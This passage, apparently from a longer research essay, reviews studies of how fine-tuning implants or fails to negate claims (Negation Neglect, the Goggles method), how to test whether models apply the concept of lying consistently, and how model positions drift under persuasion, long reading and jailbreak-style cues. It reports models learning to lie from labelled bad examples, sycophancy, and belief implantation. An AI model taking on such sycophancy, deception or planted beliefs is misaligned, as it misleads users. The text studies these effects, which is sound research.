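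These successes seem to conflict with the reversal curse, since a model that can work out that City 50337 is Paris should also be able to work out who directed "A Journey Through Time". The difference may be that identifying the city makes thousands of training examples easier to predict, because the model already knows roughly how far Paris is from Sydney. Knowing that Daphne Barrington directed the film doesn't make the film easier to predict from her name. On this explanation, training tends to store an unstated fact when the fact helps predict the text, whether or not the text implies it.

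The explanation also fits some earlier findings that *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) summarizes, in which models learned to give more weight to reliable sources than to unreliable ones. The training data also contained examples that agreed with the reliable sources and contradicted the unreliable ones, so knowing which sources to trust made those examples easier to predict.

Whether a model learns a rule can't depend only on how much the rule helps it predict the training examples. The model also has to be able to find the rule. Treutlein and colleagues' models failed to learn some functions even though the rule would have helped them predict the examples, and smaller models were particularly unreliable with complex rules.

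### Training on claims labelled false

The same explanation predicts that a model will have trouble learning from a document that describes an event at length and says separately that it never happened. Mayne, McKinney and colleagues (2026) found this problem and called it *Negation Neglect*. One claim they invented was that the pop star Ed Sheeran won the men's 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics. For each claim, they generated about 10,000 documents and added emphatic statements that none of it had happened. The Sheeran documents included online discussions about whether he should have spent £4 million on a training facility.

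Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, treated the claims as true 2.5% of the time before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the labelled documents raised this to 88.6%, almost as high as the 92.4% reached by fine-tuning on the same documents without the labels. When the negation was inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", the model mostly learned the negation correctly.

Models understand labels like these in a prompt, so ignorance of the word "false" can't explain the result. Mayne and colleagues attribute it to an inductive bias towards representing the claims as true. They found that a model can instead learn the documents describe an imaginary event, but further training moved the model away from this solution.

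The penalty for each token helps explain why. A label such as "everything below is untrue" takes up a sentence or two, while the rest of the document has hundreds of tokens about Sheeran's coach, his race and his medal, which the model can predict well by storing the claim as if it were true. Training on the document doesn't penalise it for later telling a user that Sheeran won. By contrast, training on "Ed Sheeran did not win" immediately penalises a model that expected "won" after the name. Penman (2026), in *Epistemic Goggles*, also conjectures that the relative length of the label and the document may matter.

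Labeling the documents as fiction doesn't help much either. Penman fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a much smaller open model, on documents with notes at the start and end saying their contents were imaginary. The fine-tuned models identified the claims as fictional only about 9% of the time. Slocum and colleagues had already found that a notice saying the content was false did little to weaken most implanted beliefs.

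Labelling bad examples also does little to stop a model from copying them. Penman reports that Mayne and colleagues trained a model on demonstrations of misbehaviour labelled as forbidden, and it adopted the behaviour almost as often as a model that had seen no labels. A developer who trains a model on conversations in which an assistant lies, each marked "never do this", could therefore teach it to lie.

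### Correcting the update instead of the text

Penman, an independent researcher, proposes to leave the documents alone and change how the model learns from them. In ordinary fine-tuning, each document produces a gradient g, which indicates how to adjust the weights to make the document more probable. Penman trains a set of small networks, called Goggles, to calculate a correction r, so that the weights change according to g + r. The correction is meant to make the model learn what the document says and also that it is fiction. Training the Goggles works roughly like this:

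1. A copy of the model reads a document, along with a note that it is fictional, and answers questions about it.
2. Another copy trains on the document without the note, and the Goggles correct each change to its weights.
3. This second copy answers the same questions without the document. The Goggles are then adjusted to bring its answers closer to those of the copy that saw the note.
4. Unrelated questions, on which the model should answer as it did before, keep the correction from spreading.

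Penman repeated this with about 4,000 invented subjects and four of Mayne and colleagues' six claims, then froze the Goggles and tested them on new subjects. The table gives the percentage of answers that treated the invented material as false. "The dentist" refers to an imaginary dentist in Portland, and the last two columns are averages over many imaginary people and things.

| Training | Sheeran | Dentist | 24 novelists | 50 mixed subjects |
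|---|---|---|---|---|
| Documents without labels | 22 | 30 | 1 | 7 |
| Documents with labels | 22 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Goggles, without labels | 94 | 76 | 89 | 94 |
| In-context distillation | 95 | 100 | not tested | not tested |

An appendix reports 90% for the Goggles on Sheeran instead of 94%, which doesn't change the conclusion. The Goggles barely affected the model's handling of true facts about related subjects or its scores on two general tests. Another set of Goggles taught the model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had planted the documents as part of a test. The model mentioned this when asked whether the dentist was real, but never when asked neutral questions.

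In-context distillation did at least as well on both claims where Penman tried it. It also uses a copy of the model that has been told the documents are fictional, but it trains a second copy to match the first copy's answers while the second copy learns the documents. The developer has to write new questions and collect new answers for every subject. Goggles don't require this, but one set takes about 12 hours to train on 16 high-end processors and works for only one model and one kind of label.

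Penman tested only Qwen3-8B, and found that the correction doesn't work if the later fine-tuning uses smaller steps than the Goggles were trained with. Penman also says that the effect lasts when further training pushes the model back towards the claim. But in the long runs on Sheeran and the dentist, the Goggles corrected every update from the invented documents, so those runs don't show whether the effect would last if someone later trained on the same claim without the Goggles.

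More basically, someone has to decide which documents go through the Goggles. The developer understands the negation and builds it into the update. The documents carry no label, so the model isn't learning to respect the word "false" in its training text. The method could be very useful for a known collection of false claims or bad examples, but it doesn't help with a "false" label that nobody has noticed in a large body of text.

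### What training does with "not" and "if"

Even a model's handling of "not" in a prompt depends partly on training. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that the base versions of the open models OLMo 2 and Apertus answered "False" to almost every negated statement about geography, whether or not it was true. A probe could still recover the correct answer to every statement from the models' internal activity. Later chatbot training corrected the answers. The base versions of Qwen3 and OLMo 3 judged all the statements correctly without that training.

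A finished chatbot may use "not" correctly in conversation and still come to believe a claim after training on documents that deny it. In a person, this would suggest a poor grasp of negation, because someone who reads "none of this happened" and concludes that it happened has missed an inference that seems constitutive of "not" if any inference is. But a person uses her understanding of a sentence to decide what to believe, whereas in fine-tuning the model's understanding of the denial matters only insofar as it affects the probabilities the model gives to the tokens. Negation Neglect is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the concept of negation, but strong evidence that a developer can't rely on that concept to control what training teaches.

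The case of "if" is similar. "All glon are yomp" means that if something is a glon, it is a yomp. If all troff are also glon, it follows that all troff are yomp. Lampinen and colleagues found that fine-tuning on 69 such pairs of nonsense premises led to some correct conclusions, but that models did much better with the premises in view. They suspect that some of the successes came from association. A model trained on "All X include Y" and "All Y include Z" may predict Z after "All X include", which happens to be right. The same association would give a wrong answer if the premises said "some" instead of "all", because the conclusion would no longer follow. Testing whether a trained model is using the conditional therefore requires both valid and invalid inferences.

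For the concept of lying, the safest training text puts both the negation and the conclusion in the sentences that the model has to predict, as in "The forecaster didn't lie, because she believed what she said." Training on a transcript in which an assistant calls the forecaster a liar, and is corrected only in a later note, could teach the mistake. A statement that anyone who lies believes what they are saying is false also needs to be accompanied by other text, such as passages about particular liars that state what they believed.

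## Testing whether a model applies a concept consistently

A model trained on passages about particular liars may have learned the concept of lying or only the passages. To find out which, a developer has to test it on new cases and compare its answers both with an answer key and with each other. Accuracy is the share of answers that match the key. Consistency is agreement among the model's answers to related questions, whether or not those answers are true. To have the concept is to be disposed to sort cases and draw inferences by one standard, and accuracy and consistency are only evidence of that disposition.

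A model that calls every false statement a lie, and draws its other inferences to match, is consistent but misclassifies every honest mistake. A model could also be right about most cases without a stable concept. For example, it might judge by the speaker's motive in stories about money and by nervousness in stories about courts. Its accuracy would be high because these clues usually identify the liar, but it would call a nervous, honest witness a liar and an equally nervous, honest shopkeeper truthful.

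### Putting a number on an inconsistency

Claim A entails claim B if B is true whenever A is. A model violates the entailment if it accepts A but rejects B, for example if it agrees that Dana lied when she said the shop was shut but denies that she believed it was open.

Models often answer with some probability rather than a firm yes or no. Let P(A) be the probability that the model answers "true" when asked about A. Every situation in which A is true is also one in which B is true, so a coherent thinker can't be more confident of A than of B. The size of a violation is therefore

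max(0, P(A) − P(B))

Suppose a model reads a story about Dana and gives these probabilities:

| Claim | Probability | Violation on the developer's concept | Violation on the dictionary's concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana lied that the shop was shut | 0.90 | | |
| Dana said that the shop was shut | 0.97 | 0 | 0 |
| Dana believed the shop was open | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The shop was open | 0.70 | 0 | 0.20 |

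The last row differs because a lie can be true under the developer's concept but not under the dictionary's. An evaluator therefore has to decide which inferences should hold before calculating how consistently a model applies "lie."

A model that answers "true" to everything never commits this kind of violation. To catch it, the tester also needs pairs of claims that can't both be true, such as "Dana lied that the shop was shut" and "Dana believed the shop was shut". The probabilities of the two claims shouldn't add up to more than 1, so a model that gives 0.95 to each exceeds the limit by 0.90.

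The tester should also calculate the violation in each case before averaging. If P(A) is 0.3 above P(B) in one story and 0.3 below it in another, the averages of P(A) and P(B) are equal, so comparing them would miss the violation in the first story. Averaging the violations of 0.3 and 0 gives 0.15.

### Ten inferences at once

Suppose the developer decides that ten inferences make up the role of "lie", and the model draws each of them correctly in 95% of cases. How often it draws all ten depends on how the errors are distributed:

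- If the errors are independent, it draws all ten in 0.95¹⁰ = 59.9% of cases.
- If all the errors fall in the same 5% of cases, it draws all ten in the other 95%. It can't do better, because each inference fails 5% of the time.
- If no two errors ever fall in the same case, the ten inferences spoil 10 × 5% = 50% of the cases, and the model draws all ten in the remaining 50%. It can't do worse.

If errors are independent, a model must draw each of ten inferences correctly about 99.5% of the time to get all ten right in 95% of cases. A model can therefore score very well on single questions and still often get some part of the concept's inferential role wrong.

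The highest combined score isn't always the best evidence that a model has learned the intended concept. If a model scores 95% but its errors are clustered, it may be applying a rival concept, whereas scattered errors behind a score of 59.9% may be ordinary slips. The developer learns more from a list of the failures than from either percentage.

### What to put in the test

A test of one concept needs several kinds of question, because each can go wrong for reasons that have nothing to do with the concept:

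| Task | Example for "lie" | Another possible reason for failure |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | What is a lie? | The model can't put a rule it follows into words |
| Classification | Did Dana lie in this story? | The story leaves out what she believed |
| Production | Write a story in which someone lies by telling the truth | The model is bad at plotting |
| Contrast | Change one fact so that Dana no longer lied | The model changes too much |
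| Paraphrase | Was Dana lying, or had she got it wrong? | The new wording suggests an answer |
| Invented word | "To glim" means to lie. Dana glimmed that the shop was shut. What did she believe? | The model loses track of the new word |

For classification, the most useful stories come in sets that differ in one fact at a time. For example, Dana tells Omar that the shop is shut, and the tester makes four stories by varying whether she believes it is shut and whether it really is. Under the developer's concept, Dana lies in both stories where she believes the shop is open. Under the dictionary's concept, she lies only in the one where the shop really is open. A model that calls every falsehood a lie matches the developer's concept in two of the four stories, the ordinary lie and the ordinary truth, so it would get full marks on a test with only those kinds of story.

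### Invented words

Invented words are useful because the model can't have memorised anything about them. The COMPS test states that a wug is a beaver and a dax is a gorilla, then checks whether the model assigns "has a flat tail" a higher probability after "a wug" than after "a dax". Earlier models failed this test badly, often because they attached the tail to whichever creature was mentioned last.

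Misra, Ettinger and Mahowald (2024), in *Experimental Contexts Can Facilitate Robust Semantic Property Inference in Language Models*, tested whether instructions and a few worked examples would help models work out which creature inherits a property. They used twelve open models with between 1.5 and 13 billion weights. Within each set of examples, the creature with the property was always in the same position, either first or last. The examples therefore fitted two rules, "work out which creature inherits the property" and "pick the creature in this position", much as Ada's sums fit both plus and quus. They then tested each model on cases where the two rules gave the same answer and cases where they gave different answers.

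Without examples, the models on average did no better than chance. Given instructions and up to six examples, most improved to do about as well with wugs as with beavers. But when the researchers reworded the task as a question, "Which one of them has a flat tail?", several models chose by position instead, and sometimes did worse than chance when this led them to the wrong creature. Four models that had also been trained to follow instructions did better than chance in both versions. One of these, OLMo-7B-Instruct, tended to pick the first creature even after six examples in which the right answer came last.

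These models are small and old by the standards of 2026, so the results mostly show what a test has to control for. For "lie", a tester could tell the model that to glim is to lie and to vop is to make an honest mistake. The tester could then say that Dana glimmed and Omar vopped, and ask which of them believed what they said. Half the tests should mention Omar first. Success would show that the model can transfer the role of "lie" to a word it has never seen, but only by in-context inference, because the prompt explains the word.

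### Right definitions and wrong applications

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues try to explain why a short test works for people but may not work for models. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. People misunderstand concepts in only a few such ways, so examiners can detect these misunderstandings with a few well-chosen questions.

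To make this precise, they let X be the set of all strings relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and possible examples. An interpretation f labels each string valid or invalid, f\* is the correct interpretation, and F is the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions S is a keystone if

f in F and f(x) = f\*(x) for every x in S together imply f = f\*

and no smaller set would do. In other words, a person who gets these questions right must have the concept. If a model gets them right and still has the wrong interpretation, Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Potemkin is supposed to have built. A teacher can rely on a few sums to test Ada because no child is likely to interpret "plus" as quus. The same sums are a poor test of a learner whose possible mistakes are unknown.

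They took definitions as keystones and tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model had defined a concept correctly, the researchers also asked it to:

- say whether given examples were instances of the concept
- write an instance that met certain constraints
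- edit an example so that it became, or stopped being, an instance.

The average "potemkin rates" were 0.55 for classifying examples, 0.40 for writing them and 0.40 for editing them. The researchers doubled the error rate for classification so that guessing would score 1, which means the models misclassified about 28% of the examples. They got about 40% of the writing and editing tasks wrong. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best at writing instances, with 23% wrong, and Qwen2-VL did worst, with 62%. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons before it answers, was no better overall than the ordinary DeepSeek-V3 and did worse at editing.

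Researchers have found the same gap by starting from models' failures. *CORE* (2025) reports that when models failed a mathematics exercise and were then asked to explain the relevant concept, in most cases they recited the definition correctly. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) reports that in long calculations, frontier models often apply a familiar formula even when a condition in the question rules it out, and break constraints that they can state correctly.

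### Is it the concept that is missing?

Mancoridis and colleagues say that no human would give this combination of right and wrong answers. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, points out that they had no human baseline, and that students often memorise definitions they can't apply. This objection seems right. Even people who can define "lie" may hesitate over whether Ibbieta lied. The researchers list mistakes that they think no competent person would make, but they don't measure how often people make other mistakes.

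The post also objects that the doubling makes the results harder to interpret. It halves all the figures to undo this, which gives error rates of 20% for writing and editing. But Mancoridis and colleagues describe doubling only the classification figures, so the original 40% figures should stand. The post accepts that the results are some evidence that models generalise badly, and doubts that people would do as poorly.

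Another difficulty is that a model can have a concept and still lack the skill to use it. In the paper's opening example, GPT-4o explains an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, fills in a line that doesn't rhyme, and then correctly says that the line doesn't rhyme. Mancoridis and colleagues treat this as an odd failure of understanding, but GPT-4o could equally be like a reader who knows exactly what a sonnet is and can't write one. Classification errors are better evidence of a faulty concept, because classifying doesn't require the model to compose anything. However, the labels used to identify those errors can be doubtful. For the psychological biases, behavioural scientists judged 40 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they are overreacting, and experts can reasonably disagree about whether a short post shows a particular bias.

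Mancoridis and colleagues considered the objection that giving one correct definition is too weak a test of understanding. They also required models to classify several examples correctly, and then counted a model as understanding the concept only if it answered ten more questions correctly. Models that met the extra requirement did only modestly better. But ten correct answers in a row is a demanding standard. A model that classifies 72% of examples correctly, with independent errors, would meet it about 4% of the time, and one that classifies 95% correctly would meet it about 60% of the time. Ordinary, scattered errors would therefore produce few such successes.

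The finding that matters most to a developer is that a correct definition was a poor guide to whether these models would apply the concept correctly. The objections above don't undermine this finding, because it doesn't depend on a comparison with people. It is also consistent with the cases in which models wrote a correct formula and then misapplied it, or recited a specification they didn't follow.

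### Checking a model against itself

Writing an answer key for "lie" takes work, and people may dispute the answers. An easier test is to have the model produce an answer and then, in a separate conversation, check it. *Improving LLMs via Validator-to-Generator Alignment* (2026) defines a model as consistent if the answers it accepts as a checker are exactly those to which it gives a probability above zero as a writer. The answers need not be right, so a model that counts nitrogen as a noble gas in both roles passes. Taken literally, the definition is too strict for a standard language model, which gives every token at least a tiny probability. In practice, a tester has to choose a probability threshold above zero.

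*RankAlign* (2025) criticises earlier work for checking only the answers that the model had produced, and argues that the two roles should agree about all candidate answers. If a model always gives the same example of a lie, such as a boy who denies breaking a window, it will recognise that example as a lie and pass. A much harder test is to ask the model to judge Ibbieta's statement and measure how likely it would be to offer that statement as an example.

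Mancoridis and colleagues used the simple version to find out whether models had a wrong but coherent concept or conflicting ones. They asked each model for an instance or a non-instance of a concept, then asked it whether the result was an instance. The two answers conflicted in about 32% of cases for GPT-4o and fewer than 2% for o3-mini, and the average over nine models was 11%. They also asked models to write new questions about a concept, answer them, sometimes with a deliberate small mistake, and then grade the answers. In about 31% of cases, the grade didn't match whether the answer was supposed to be correct.

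They report this second figure in doubled form, as 0.62, and call it a lower bound on potemkin understanding. If a model rejects its own answer, either the answer or the grade is wrong, but if it accepts a wrong answer, the test misses the mistake. In their example, one person says that her father's grandfather and another person's mother's grandfather were brothers. The model correctly answered that the two people were third cousins, then marked its answer wrong.

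The argument shows that the model made an error, but it doesn't quite show that the model misunderstands the concept. The model may have miscounted a generation when grading, even though it has the right concept of a third cousin. Or it may accidentally write a correct answer when asked for a wrong one and then rightly accept it, which the test would also count as a failure. The two tests also rank the models differently, so they don't measure a single trait of coherence. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the most inconsistent about their own examples but were among the better models at grading their own answers, while o3-mini was nearly perfect on the examples and did worse than either at grading.

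Some difference between the roles is normal. *UQ* (2025) reports that models' ability to check answers to hard questions grows faster than their ability to produce them, and that a model that is better at answering isn't always better at checking. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro was better than o3 at answering but worse at checking. A mismatch may therefore reflect the difficulty of one of the tasks.

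### Newer models, and consistent mistakes

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, extended the self-checking tests to ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Their study follows up the work on potemkin understanding but doesn't compare definitions with applications. The models drew 491 concepts from exam and workplace questions and took twelve tests on them. In one, a model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, then answers it. In another, it gives an example of a concept and some attributes, then says whether the example has them. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the six-yard line on a football pitch as clearly marked, frequently observed and strategically important, then denied that it had all these attributes.

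To compare tests with different numbers of options, Mancoridis and Hitzig correct for guessing. If a model agrees with itself in a proportion C of cases, and guessing would give p, the score is

(C − p) / (1 − p)

so 0 means no better than guessing and 1 means perfect agreement. The average score was 0.89 when models had written an example of a concept, but 0.67 when they had written a non-example. Rewriting questions went much worse, with several models close to chance. A model can fail there by leaving a correct option in the question, which would be a mistake in editing.

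To measure how much of this is noise, they also ran 200 of the tests five times each with identical prompts. On average, 92.3% of the runs agreed with the most common result, so a tester shouldn't read much into a difference of a few points from a single run.

Their most surprising result was that, after allowing for scores on a medical exam, more consistent models repeated more of the medical mistakes that doctors had confirmed in a separate collection. A rise of 0.1 in the consistency score went with about 12% higher odds of a mistake. One would expect this if some models reliably apply a faulty rule, because the checker would then approve the writer's mistakes.

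However, the pattern holds only between models. Within a single model, the concepts it used most consistently weren't the ones it made most mistakes with. There were 440 combinations of model and concept but only ten models, so a few unusual models could have a large effect. Much of the association also comes from one of the twelve tests, which checks whether a model will give, and then endorse, a correct answer with incomplete reasoning. A model that does this may also leave safety warnings out of medical advice, so the association could partly reflect a tolerance for incomplete answers. Mancoridis and Hitzig say that they can't yet separate consistency from a general tendency to approve. The result is still a good reason not to replace an answer key with a check of whether a model agrees with itself.

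### From a failure to a missing concept

Psychologists distinguish competence from performance. A student who knows the material may fail an exam because she is nervous, and one who doesn't may pass by cheating. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) define a model's competence as its computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, a definition that doesn't mention knowledge. They complain that researchers readily use the distinction to discount a model's successes but seldom to explain its failures.

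A model can fail a test of a concept because the test also demands an irrelevant skill. To test grammar, for example, researchers can ask a model whether "every child has studied" or "every child have studied" is the better sentence, or they can compare the probabilities it gives to the two sentences. Models often do better when researchers compare probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, makes the same point about tests of whether a model understands that people can have false beliefs. A model without chatbot training may be unable to answer in the required format but still give the right continuation a higher probability than the wrong one.

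A model may give "she knew it was open" a high probability after "she lied that it was shut" only because "lied" and "knew" often occur together. The test therefore needs a contrasting sentence that also contains "lied", such as "she denied that she had lied".

A model's answer can also depend on how much computation it does first. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can run some of its layers repeatedly before it answers. It was given a sentence about mini lamps made from glow sticks and jars, in which someone needed larger jars because something was too big. Asked to fill in what was too big, the model at first favoured "jars", but after more repetitions it correctly favoured "glow sticks". The weights were the same both times, so the early mistake didn't show that the model was unable to solve the problem.

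The appeal to competence can also explain away any failure by a model, because someone can always say that conditions weren't ideal, just as defenders of the dispositional reply to Kripke can always say that they weren't normal. To avoid this, the excuse has to imply a prediction. If the format caused the failure, changing the format should remove it. For example, models that solve puzzles such as "ABC becomes ABE, so what does MNO become?" do worse when the alphabet is scrambled. Some researchers conclude that the models can't reason by analogy. Others reply that the scrambled version requires counting, which models do badly without a tool. Giving the models a counting tool, or removing the need to count, would test this reply.

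A developer may also care more about performance than competence, because users are affected by what the model actually does. If it wrongly calls someone a liar, that person isn't helped by the fact that it would have judged correctly with more time. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. More demonstrations may help a model that lacks the concept, while a model that has the concept but misreads long stories may need more time to reason.

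### People and judges as the standard

People also apply concepts inconsistently. In the experiment about Karen and the swimming pool, many English speakers gave answers that seemed to conflict, but nobody concludes that they lack the concept of lying. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a tendency to judge other minds by an exaggerated view of human ability, which leads researchers to expect near-perfect scores from a model while overlooking people's mistakes.

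A comparison between people and models is fair only if both take the same test. In one study that Millière and Rathkopf discuss, people beat models at matching verbs to subjects in sentences with several nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better. A fair test of "lie" would give people the same stories as the model, in the same varied wordings, and count how many people draw all ten inferences. If only 70% do, a model that manages 75% isn't obviously deficient, though a developer with a fixed standard may still want more.

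The answer key and the judge can also be wrong. *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) reports that experts regraded answers in six physics benchmarks and found flaws in all six, including wrong solutions, ambiguous questions and grading mistakes. Faulty benchmark material accounted for 63% of the apparent errors they audited, and on two benchmarks, grading mistakes were the main problem.

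Even a small error rate in the judge has a large effect on a combined score. Suppose a model draws all ten inferences about lying correctly, and the judge independently misgrades 5% of its answers. The model will then seem to draw all ten in only 59.9% of cases, the same score it would get if it had made those errors itself. If the judge's concept of lying differs from the one being tested, its errors will be systematic. For example, a judge with the dictionary's concept will mark the model wrong on every story like Ibbieta's.

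*The Grounding Gap* (2026) compares the properties that people and models list for abstract concepts, using a small Gemini model to sort the properties into categories. To check the sorting, the researchers re-sorted the lists from three frontier models by hand. This changed the average correlation between models and people by only 0.014, far less than the gap they were trying to explain. Models could recover the dimensions underlying people's concepts when asked for ratings, but didn't use those dimensions as people do when freely listing properties. A model may therefore seem to have a human-like concept in one task and not in another, even when the sorting is reliable.

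### When there is no crisp belief

An entailment violation is clearest when the model definitely accepts one claim and definitely rejects another that follows from it. Often the model's acceptance or rejection isn't that definite, as with the model trained on inverse-cube gravity. A tester can still separately measure what the model says about a claim when asked directly, whether it uses the claim in tasks that don't mention it, whether it stands by the claim when told to examine it, and whether it acts on the claim when a mistake would hurt someone.

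Even within one of these tendencies, two models can have the same average and behave differently. Suppose a tester asks in twenty different wordings whether a lie can be true. One model says yes to each wording with a probability of about 0.7. Another always says yes to fourteen of the wordings and no to the other six. Both average 0.7, but the first model resembles someone who is unsure, while the second follows a rule that depends on the wording. The tester can't distinguish them by asking each question once, but can by asking each one many times or reading the probabilities directly.

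Slocum and colleagues compare the trained model with a model told to pretend, which is a good control for any of these measures. If the pretending model scores as well as the trained one, the measure can't distinguish belief from pretence. High-stakes scenarios are a better test than direct questions, but some models may keep up a role even when the consequences seem harmful, so passing this test doesn't prove belief either.

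Which of these tendencies should count depends on what the model is for. A company that uses a model to sort customer complaints needs it to separate lies from honest mistakes however the customer words the complaint. It may not matter much if the same model gives inconsistent answers when asked in the abstract whether a lie can be true. Consistency on that question matters much more for a model that teaches philosophy.

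## Whether trained commitments survive pressure, long use and further training

A company that uses a model to sort complaints needs it to keep sorting them correctly when a customer argues back, at the end of a long session, and after the next update. Whether a model's commitment is stable depends on which change it has to survive. For example, a model might keep treating honest mistakes as honest when a user rewords the question, but stop when the user objects.

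Some changes of answer are improvements. Suppose the model has concluded that Dana was mistaken about the shop, and a user then produces a message in which Dana admits she knew it was open. The model should now say that she lied. It has changed its verdict but kept the developer's rule that a liar believes what she says is false. It loses a commitment only if nothing in the new situation justifies the change:

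| Change | Lost commitment | Justified revision |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | It says Dana "lied" but denies that she "told a lie" | The new wording adds that she knew the shop was open |
| A user's disagreement | "I think she lied" is enough to change its verdict | The user quotes Dana's admission |
| Long conversation or reading | After many stories about crooked shopkeepers, it calls honest mistakes lies | The stories show that this shopkeeper makes the same "mistake" every Friday |
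| Move from chat to tool use | It explains lying correctly in chat but files honest mistakes under "lies" | The filing system defines "lies" more broadly |
| Later training | Fine-tuning on sloppy records makes it call every error a lie | The developer has changed the specification |

### Rewording a question

*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a way to train a model to ignore differences that shouldn't matter. It aims at two problems. Sycophancy is telling users what they seem to want to hear, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse. One version of the method works like this:

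1. The model answers a plain question x, such as whether Dana lied when she misread the opening hours. The developer keeps its answer, y.
2. The developer adds an irrelevant cue to the question, such as "I really hope the answer is yes", to make a new prompt x′.
3. Training makes y more probable after x′, by reducing L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x′, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Another version trains the network's internal activity on x′ to resemble its activity on x. The researchers had expected this to be more effective, but training on outputs defended better against jailbreaks. The advantage of training on internal activity was that it hardly affected how often the model refused harmless requests.

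The method uses the model's own answers, so nobody has to write ideal ones, but it can also reinforce the model's mistakes. If the model wrongly calls Dana a liar when asked plainly, the training teaches it to call her a liar whatever the user hopes. Someone also has to decide which differences are irrelevant. If x′ added "her diary says she knew it was open", the training would teach the model to ignore evidence.

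### A user's disagreement

An objection can be evidence too, because users often have information that a model lacks. Its weight depends on how much more often users object to wrong verdicts than to right ones. Suppose the model is 90% confident that Dana didn't lie, and users object to 30% of its wrong verdicts and 10% of its right ones. Before the objection, the odds that the model is right are 9 to 1. The objection is three times as likely if the model is wrong, so the odds fall to 3 to 1, or 75% confidence. The model should lower its confidence but give the same verdict. If the user then repeats the objection without adding anything, that is almost no new evidence, and the model's confidence should hardly change.

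Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured how far models move in practice. They asked a model a question, let it talk with another model for up to ten rounds, and asked the same question again. The questions were 30 requests that raised safety issues and 30 moral dilemmas, with three runs of each. In some conversations the two models debated. In others, one tried to persuade the other with a particular technique, such as giving information or using "elite cues", which appeal to the views of prominent people. The table shows how often the model's stated position changed:

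| Model | Debate | Information | Elite cues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7% | 72.7% | 64.4% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9% | 27.2% | 15.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4% | 24.4% | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4% | 37.8% | 42.2% |

If the models were responding mainly to evidence, we would expect information to move them much more than the opinions of prominent people do. That was true of Claude, and to a lesser extent of GPT-5, but not of the two open models. Some of GPT-5's changes were more than marginal. After a debate, its agreement rating on a scale from 0 to 100 moved an average of 29.2 points away from its original side.

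These figures don't show that GPT-5 would give up half of what its developer taught it. Geng and colleagues chose safety requests on which one model complied and another refused, and moral dilemmas are hard by design. A model may well have less settled views on these cases than on whether an honest mistake is a lie. It is also less clear what counts as evidence on a moral question, since a good argument might justify a change of mind without supplying new facts.

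Whether a commitment survives pressure also depends on how the model acquired it. In Slocum and colleagues' experiments, beliefs learned by training on synthetic documents mostly survived argument, while beliefs given in a prompt often didn't.

Reinforcement learning can make a model less susceptible to harmful prompts without making it less responsive to helpful ones. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) replaced 5% of an OpenAI model's usual training data with realistic conversations in which the model was rewarded for traits such as truthfulness and openness to correction. They then told the model to play a character who gives bad medical advice. Its average score on five health and mental-health tests fell from 0.455 to about 0.336, whereas the score of a model with the same amount of ordinary training fell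 from 0.395 to 0.144. When the prompt instead described a careful medical adviser, both models' scores rose by about 0.09.

### Long conversations and long reading

Geng and colleagues also varied the length of the persuasion from two to ten rounds. The stated positions of GPT-5 and Claude 4 Sonnet changed mostly in the early rounds, while their actions kept changing as the conversation got longer. The researchers measured actions by giving a model a task and a set of tools, each of which implied a position. For example, a model asked about veganism might have to choose a restaurant.

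Models can change their stated positions without anyone arguing with them. In another experiment, models read up to 80,000 words by or about political and historical figures, half of them conservative and half progressive, and answered 51 political survey questions before and after. Grok 4 changed its stated position on 27.2% of the questions, Claude 4 Sonnet on 18.4% and GPT-5 on 13.5%. Longer reading generally led to more changes with the conservative texts, while changes with the progressive texts tended to come early.

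When the models searched for their own material instead, no model changed more than 10.8% of its stated positions. Their actions changed more. After doing research, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 9.5% of its stated positions but 23.6% of its actions. A developer who checks for drift only by asking the model what it thinks could therefore miss much of it. Some changes would probably occur without any reading. Mancoridis and Hitzig found that runs with identical prompts sometimes gave different results, so GPT-5's 1.7% change after research may be noise.

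It is harder to say whether the models should have changed their minds. A person who reads a good book on gun control may reasonably do so. But she should also allow for the fact that someone chose the book, and that an equally long one might argue the other side. Probability theory suggests a test. For any claim A and any two pieces of evidence E₁ and E₂,

P(A | E₁, E₂) = P(A | E₂, E₁)

so the order of the evidence shouldn't matter. A tester could have one copy of a model read the conservative book first and another copy read the progressive book first. If each copy ends up agreeing with whichever book it read last, something other than the evidence has moved it.

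The same test would work for "lie". A model might read a long defence of Grotius's view that misleading a robber isn't lying and an equally long criticism of it, in either order. If the order changes whether the model counts misleading the robber as lying, the last thing it read has more influence on it than the developer's specification. The drift normally ends with the conversation, unless the system stores notes from earlier sessions and puts them back into the prompt.

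### From chat to tools

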